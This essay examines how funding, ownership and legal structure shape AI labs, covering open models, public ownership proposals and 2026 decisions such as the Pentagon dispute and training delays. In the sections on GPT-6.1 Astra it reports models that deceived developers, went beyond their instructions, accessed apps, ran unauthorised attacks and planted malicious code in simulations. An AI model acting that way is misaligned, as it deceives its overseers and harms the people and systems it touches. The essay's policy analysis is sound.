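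Apertus: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The Swiss team therefore used nearly twice as much computing as DeepSeek in the main training run and produced a much weaker model. The formula leaves out small experiments beforehand and further training afterwards, and DeepSeek probably did more of both. DeepSeek also had a more efficient design and was less strict about which data it used. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that truly open projects have to do without some data and that this makes their models worse. A government that wanted a frontier model would therefore have to pay for years of trial and error by specialist staff, as well as chips.

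| | DeepSeek R1 | Olmo 3 | Apertus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released | January 2025 | Late 2025 | September 2025 |
| Main funder | High-Flyer | A foundation created under Paul Allen's instructions | Swiss public institutions |
| Known or estimated cost | $5.6 million for V3's final run | Part of a budget that includes $152 million over five years | About $36 million of computing |
| Licence | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
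| Training data | Not published | Published | Public sources, with scripts to rebuild it |
| Performance | Matched or beat an OpenAI model on several tests | Ahead of other fully open base models | About two years behind the best American models |

The Apertus cost is a rough estimate. LM Studio's *Apertus v1.5* gives the training time as six months on 4,096 Nvidia chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the rate DeepSeek used for V3, that would cost $36 million. The actual cost is probably lower, because the team did not always use all the chips.

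All three models in the table were trained on Nvidia chips, regardless of who paid for them. Two other projects used chips from other large companies. The first Olmo model relied partly on a Finnish supercomputer with AMD chips, according to the acknowledgements in *OLMo* (2024), and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips.

The funders made a clearer difference to languages, data and documentation. Investors would not have asked Apertus to support Romansh, for example. But the three labs differ from each other as much as they differ from the commercial labs, and DeepSeek, which got closest to the frontier, disclosed the least about its data.

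### Do open releases spread power?

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West (2024) doubt that open releases do much to weaken large companies' control of AI. They accept that open models are easier to inspect, reuse and adapt. But they argue that someone who downloads a model still needs computers to run it and a way to reach users, and that a few companies control both. Meta and Google also created the standard software for building models. Those companies can adopt improvements that outsiders make without pay, and can cite openness when they ask for lighter regulation.

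*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that openness lets more people decide how a model should behave. Perplexity, for example, removed R1's political restrictions, and AI Singapore adapted models for its region's languages. An organisation with its own copy of the weights also doesn't have to worry that the developer will raise the price or withdraw the model. Public AI offers Apertus on its own site, so the public can use it without going through the largest companies (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*).

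This reply works well for people who use an existing model but is much weaker for anyone who wants to build the next one. Ai2 released everything needed to study Olmo, but Microsoft, with billions to spend on compute, could still hire the people who knew how to improve it. Nvidia gains from both open and closed models because both need chips, which may help explain why it funds some of Ai2's work.

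DeepSeek is the best counterexample. It learned from published research, got close to the frontier without an American cloud company's money and released the resulting model for free. Open research helped it catch up but didn't fund the work of staying near the frontier, and less than 18 months after R1 it was raising billions from Tencent and others.

### Public computers and public shares

Governments could pay for the computers and leave universities or nonprofits to build the models. This is the cheapest proposal and the quickest to start, since many countries already have supercomputers. Such a programme can help small languages and research that needs full access to the data, as Apertus shows. But Apertus takes up a significant share of Switzerland's public computing for AI, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledged to Ibrahim that people disagree about this. Someone has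 to decide which projects get the computers, and politicians may prefer a national chatbot to less visible work such as safety testing. Most of the money for new chips would also go to Nvidia.

Public ownership of shares in the labs would do more about who gets the profits. Sam Altman proposed a version in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would hand over 2.5% of their value every year to a national fund, and could pay in shares. If a company always paid in new shares and the fund never sold any, the fund's stake after n years would be

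1 − 0.975ⁿ

or about 22% after ten years and 40% after twenty. The government would pay nothing up front, because the existing shareholders bear the cost through dilution. A law could set up the fund quickly, but the stake would take a decade to become large.

Owning shares alone would do little to change what a lab builds. If the fund held 22% of Anthropic's Class A stock, it would have 11% of the general vote while the founders' special share exists, and no say over the four directors the trust chooses. The government would also gain when the share price rose, which could make it less willing to regulate. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar conflict of interest.

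Giving the government real voting power carries a different danger, because a government that chose a lab's board could rewrite the lab's policies. The Pentagon could not do this in its dispute with Anthropic over military use, although it could punish the company. Whether public control makes a lab safer therefore depends heavily on who is in office, and voters cannot easily judge decisions about classified military work.

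### Collective ownership

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers cannot align AI with human values in an economy that is not aligned with human wellbeing. This is because companies competing for growth have reason to put profit and speed ahead of safety. They propose turning the core AI labs into collectively owned nonprofits with a social purpose. They would also cap data centres' energy use and favour specialised tools over autonomous agents.

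One doubtful step in the argument is O'Neill and colleagues' claim that developing general AI in a growth-driven economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. Labs train models on text and on tasks such as writing code, and a company's goal of growth does not automatically become its model's goal. The simpler claim that competition for revenue leaves less time and money for safety doesn't depend on this step and has better support.

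It is also unclear who should make up the collective. O'Neill and colleagues view worker cooperatives favorably, but add that everyone on Earth has a stake in AI, which they take as a strong argument for national or international ownership. The choice matters because a worker cooperative would have given OpenAI's employees a formal vote in November 2023, when nearly all of them sided with the investors. But if the cooperative could not be sold, its members would have had no share sale to protect and might have chosen differently.

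Buying both OpenAI and Anthropic would cost about $2.65 trillion at the valuations they were seeking in November 2026. If the US government took them over, the Constitution would require it to pay for them. The new owners would also inherit the labs' contracts, including Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in orders. To pay for those, a nonprofit would have to keep expanding its sales almost as fast as the company it replaced, unless taxpayers covered the difference. OpenAI's history is another reason for doubt, because it was a nonprofit with no shareholders when its founders concluded that they needed investors.

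O'Neill and colleagues also suggest an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. Governments could build one without buying any company, and no single country could easily use it for its own ends. But CERN runs on less than $2 billion a year, under a fifth of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter alone. An even greater obstacle is how long such a laboratory might take to build. European governments first resolved to set up CERN in 1951 and its first accelerator started in 1957, whereas DeepSeek released R1 less than two years after it was founded.

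## Whether legal structure changed what the labs built and released

No government or cooperative has built a lab on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, so evidence about legal structure has to come from existing companies. The useful cases are decisions in which keeping to the mission required a sacrifice. In Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says the "real test" of a public benefit corporation comes when the benefit becomes expensive.

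### Why a company might drop its mission

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to give up their social commitments over time. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by dropping such a commitment. A small shareholder who disapproves will still sell if

g > p × d

where g is the gain from selling, d is what the shareholder would pay to prevent the harm if the choice were theirs alone, and p is the chance that their shares decide the outcome. Suppose the gain is $300 and the shareholder would pay $10,000 to prevent the harm, but the chance of deciding the outcome is one in a million. The right-hand side is then one cent, so the shareholder sells, as do most of the others. Boards that want to keep their jobs drop the commitment before a bidder appears.

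The law professor Stavros Gadinis gives Ortutay a similar example. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong owner for a public forum in 2022, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. A public benefit charter is meant to let directors refuse such an offer.

A takeover of this kind would be very hard at Anthropic, where the trust's directors and the founders can each block a sale. But the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that the labs have defended themselves against the wrong people. It calls employees and suppliers with large equity stakes "superstakeholders", who profit from the company's growth as shareholders do but can also cripple it by withdrawing their labour or computing power. It argues that OpenAI's board lost in November 2023 because it had no shareholders to fear and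 so underestimated everyone else with a stake in the profits.

The article acknowledges that this account of 2023 is speculative. It also assumes that staff with shares will push for profit, but some have done the opposite. Google's researchers usually receive part of their pay in shares, yet hundreds of employees opposed the company's Pentagon contract. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before its listing and said the labs were "gambling with our lives". Equity probably changes what most employees want, but labs also recruit people who worry about AI.

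### Lévesque's comparison of three labs

Lévesque compares the labs' legal structures with their conduct. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have different legal forms but state roughly the same purpose, that AI should benefit humanity. OpenAI can also be compared with itself over time, because it has been a charity, a capped-profit company and a public benefit corporation. Lévesque finds that the three companies behave in much the same way, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". She attributes this to the high cost of training and running models, which forces the labs to keep raising money.

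Alphabet complicates that explanation because it can fund Google DeepMind from its own profits. If it behaves like the other two, the need to please investors cannot be the whole reason. Competition for customers might explain the similarity. OpenAI's changes over time are also hard to interpret, because the company grew enormously and gained serious rivals while its legal form was changing.

*Coming Soon*, AI Now's announcement of the report, states the conclusion more cautiously, saying that structure alone does not force a company to act on its mission. Several decisions from 2026 support that version but contradict the claim about "any" tension.

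### Ten decisions

In the table, "money" means the decision favoured revenue or growth, and "mission" means the lab gave something up for its stated purpose. "None known" means there is no public account of the trustees, the charity's directors or their committees using their powers.

| Decision | Favoured | Who decided | Use of a mission lock | Other explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
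| xAI adds companion characters to Grok, July 2025 | Money | Musk's managers | No lock existed | Competition for users |
| OpenAI announces advertising in ChatGPT, January 2026 | Money | Management | None known | Heavy losses; most users pay nothing |
| Anthropic promises to keep advertising out of Claude, February 2026 | Mission | Management | None known | Businesses supply most of its revenue |
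| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Mission | Dario Amodei | None known | Leaders' beliefs; reputation with staff and customers |
| OpenAI signs with the Pentagon, February 2026 | Money | Management | None known | Relations with the government; belief in helping democracies |
| Google signs with the Pentagon, April 2026 | Money | Google's executives | No lock existed | The same |
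| Anthropic's prospectus makes slowing down depend on rivals, October 2026 | Money | Management and board | Trustees had a right to be consulted on safety policy | Competition |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Mission | Management | None known | A faulty product; lawsuits; reputation |
| OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, October 2026 | Disputed | Management | None known | OpenAI cites its rules on sensitive information |
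| Anthropic delays a training run, November 2026 | Mission | Management | None known | Leaders' beliefs; fear of theft |

Counting the rows would be misleading because labs publicise their restraint, while managers who override warnings have reason to keep quiet. The public record therefore probably makes the labs look better than they are. Journalists correct some of this bias, but mostly when an employee talks to them.

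### Advertising and companions

In May 2024 Sam Altman called advertising in AI "uniquely unsettling" and a last resort, but OpenAI announced personalised advertisements less than two years later. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) takes the reversal as a sign that company ethics rarely withstand the pressure of quarterly earnings. The charity's strongest legal protection did not cover this decision. The attorneys general's terms require OpenAI's directors to ignore shareholders' interests on safety and security issues, but allow them to weigh profit when deciding how to pay for ChatGPT.

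Anthropic gave up less by refusing to show advertisements in its products than OpenAI would have. It earns most of its money from businesses, which would not want advertisements in their software. The promise fits its mission and also helps it compete with OpenAI for customers.

Companion products are chatbots that a company designs to act as a friend or romantic partner. xAI's first, an animated character called Ani, flirted with users. Neither xAI nor Meta had an outside body to object. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it, so publicity changed the rules without any change in who controlled the company. People also confide in general chatbots, so a lab with a mission lock can face similar complaints. Fortune (2026) notes several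 wrongful death lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence.

### The Pentagon's terms

The US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused, arguing that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democracy. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break and said it ruled out the same two uses, although it accepted the "any lawful purpose" wording.

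The contract was a small sacrifice because even if all $200 million had arrived in one year, it would have been about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The designation was a much larger threat because it could have driven away companies that also work for the Pentagon. Amodei held his position before he could know how much business he would lose. Claude then rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly.

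OpenAI and Anthropic both had mission locks but chose differently, and Google and xAI, which had none, chose much as OpenAI did. Having a mission lock therefore doesn't predict which labs refused. Amodei's beliefs are a better explanation, and the benefit corporation form at most made it easier for him to act on them. An ordinary company's board could probably have defended the same refusal as protecting the company's reputation.

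### Safety rules under competition

In September 2023, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards, regardless of what other labs did. By 2026, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would slow down only if its rivals did.

The trustees had some chance to object. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's safety policy under which the company consults the trust on policy changes and sends it reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and a safety officer decide whether to release a model and tell the board and the trust before releasing it. This gives trustees more warning than the company's charter requires. However, management can change a policy more easily than a charter, and being consulted does not let the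 trustees block a decision. The evaluation gives Anthropic 75% for having oversight from outside its board, but this score does not measure whether that oversight has ever changed a decision.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025 required safeguards during development, not only at release, for any model that reached a "Critical" level of danger. In August 2026 the company reported early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach that level in cybersecurity (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*), and it began rewriting the framework at the same time. The timing invites suspicion, but OpenAI also accepted new monitoring that requires about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

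### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan, and the company confirmed this the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond its instructions without checking back.

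Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra even though doing so hurt the company. OpenAI's annual developer event was the next day, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. But the loss was limited. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it still had new models to sell. OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, roughly a month after the cancelled release.

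The older GPT-6 Astra was not clearly safe either. On the day OpenAI cancelled Astra's successor, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had invented identities to deceive developers and planted malicious code. OpenAI held the unreleased model to a stricter standard than Astra, which it was already selling and which would have cost far more to withdraw.

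No public account says that the charity's safety committee ordered the cancellation. OpenAI's leaders normally make such decisions themselves. They may have expected the committee to object, or they may never have thought about it. They also had plenty of reasons that would apply at an ordinary company:

- Five days earlier, Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).
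- California was investigating the attack on Hugging Face and had subpoenaed OpenAI that month.
- Businesses have little use for software that lies and ignores the limits of its task.

Some people suspected the cancellation was a publicity stunt, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Jackson doubts it, because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models. The cancellation is good evidence that a lab will sometimes put safety ahead of a launch, but it provides little evidence about whether a charity has to own the lab for that to happen.

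### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job.

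Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the messages. The two accounts are partly compatible, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing something useful for safety. The effect on other staff may matter more. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. The charity's part-time committee can only halt a dangerous model if somebody tells it about the danger, so it has a strong interest in finding out whether the three are right.

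### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he writes that Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. No incident had forced the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it if its rivals carried on.

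In the first year after September, an average of about $8.4 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments falls due every six weeks, but the delay costs much less than that because the computers stay in use. Amodei also paused the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. That pause may cost more, since customers cannot buy the withheld models.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Other labs keep working during the delay, and so do Anthropic's own researchers. The estimate doesn't measure the benefit of better security, which was the delay's main purpose. But it illustrates why one lab's mission lock could work perfectly and still have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

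The investment firm Variant argues in *AI Governance* that a coordinated slowdown would hold competitors in place while Anthropic was ahead, so Anthropic's financial interest matched its mission. This cynical explanation fits Amodei's calls for the whole industry to slow down, but not a delay that Anthropic imposed only on itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) traces those calls back to an essay in September.

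Anthropic's structure may have helped make the delay possible, even though no trustee is known to have used any of their powers. Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after the listing, when ordinary shareholders could neither replace the board nor reverse the decision. But Mark Zuckerberg has had the same protection from shareholders at Meta for years. It lets leaders act on their beliefs, and Anthropic's leaders happen to believe that the industry is moving too fast.

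### Powers that nobody has used

Rosenbacke and colleagues would not yet count most of these protections as control. They want labs to name the person who can stop a system and to show that the person has used that power or tested it under independent observation. OpenAI's old board met that standard in November 2023, though its decision was reversed within days. OpenAI's present charity and Anthropic's trust have not yet met it.

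Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, warn that people with the power to protect a mission may hurt both investors and the mission by using it. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states withdrew pension money from Unilever, which then sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling there. OpenAI's board came close to a similar result in 2023, when the staff nearly left for Microsoft because it had dismissed Altman.

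Fried and Reiter give a good reason to prepare carefully before using a lock, but a weaker case against having one. Unilever's investors bore most of the cost of the ice cream dispute, whereas an AI lab can seriously harm people who never invested in it and have no vote under the ordinary rules.

### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark

Denmark has much longer experience of charities controlling large companies, such as the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg, where foundations hold most of the votes. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer than others. *Amoral Drift* also concludes from the research that such companies are relatively successful. Investors therefore have little reason to assume that control by a charity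 will ruin a business.

The design of the foundation seems to matter. Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, found that foundation-owned Danish companies did better when the foundation kept more distance from their managers, for instance through separate boards. OpenAI does badly on this measure because its two boards have nearly the same members. Anthropic's trustees are more separate. But *Amoral Drift* cites research suggesting that foundation directors also need to feel like owners, and argues that trustees with one-year terms are unlikely to. This objection is less serious because the terms can be renewed without limit.

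Danish foundations do use their votes. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chair and six other independent directors announced they would leave after the controlling foundation demanded more new directors than they would accept. The foundation thought the board had reacted too slowly to changes in the American market for weight-loss drugs. The case shows that a charity can replace most of a powerful company's board, but the foundation did so to make the company more competitive.

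These findings don't carry over easily to AI safety. The studies mainly measure profit, survival and the treatment of managers, and none could test whether a foundation would hold back a very profitable but dangerous product. Most of the companies were established businesses that could fund their growth from their own earnings, while OpenAI still spends about twice what it takes in. A public regulator supervises Danish foundations that own companies. The attorneys general oversee the OpenAI Foundation, but no public authority supervises Anthropic's trust in that way.

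### Making the labs keep their promises

Lévesque thinks stock market listings will weaken the labs' incentives to put mission first but give campaigners two new tools, shareholder activism and securities law. Campaigners can buy shares and propose resolutions. At Anthropic they cannot win a general vote as long as the founders agree with each other, so a resolution would work mainly through publicity.

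Securities law may be more useful because a listed company that misleads investors about something important can owe them compensation when the truth comes out and the shares fall. If Anthropic told investors that it tested every model for a certain danger and then skipped the tests, shareholders could sue. But the law wouldn't compensate the public for the danger. Shareholders could also sue over a safety delay that they thought the company had hidden from them, so the law might discourage caution unless the company disclosed its plans early.

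*Amoral Drift* considers ways to change the incentives of the employees and investors it blames for the drift. It suggests paying staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it doesn't, with an outside body such as Anthropic's trust judging the results. But such awards usually depend on about three years of results, and the worst harm from a model might come later. The article also discusses bonds that a company need not repay if it keeps its social commitments, and low-interest loans that turn into shares if it abandons them. Both would give investors a reason to defend the mission, but few investors would accept those terms for the hundreds of billions of dollars that a frontier lab needs.

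Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that before each important decision, any lab could, on its own, record who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided, and publish a summary. Outsiders could then learn whether OpenAI's safety committee had any part in a case like GPT-6.1 Astra. But a record would not stop a determined chief executive. Jackson argues that governments should be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Such a rule would also bind Google, Meta and xAI, which have no trust or charity overseeing them.
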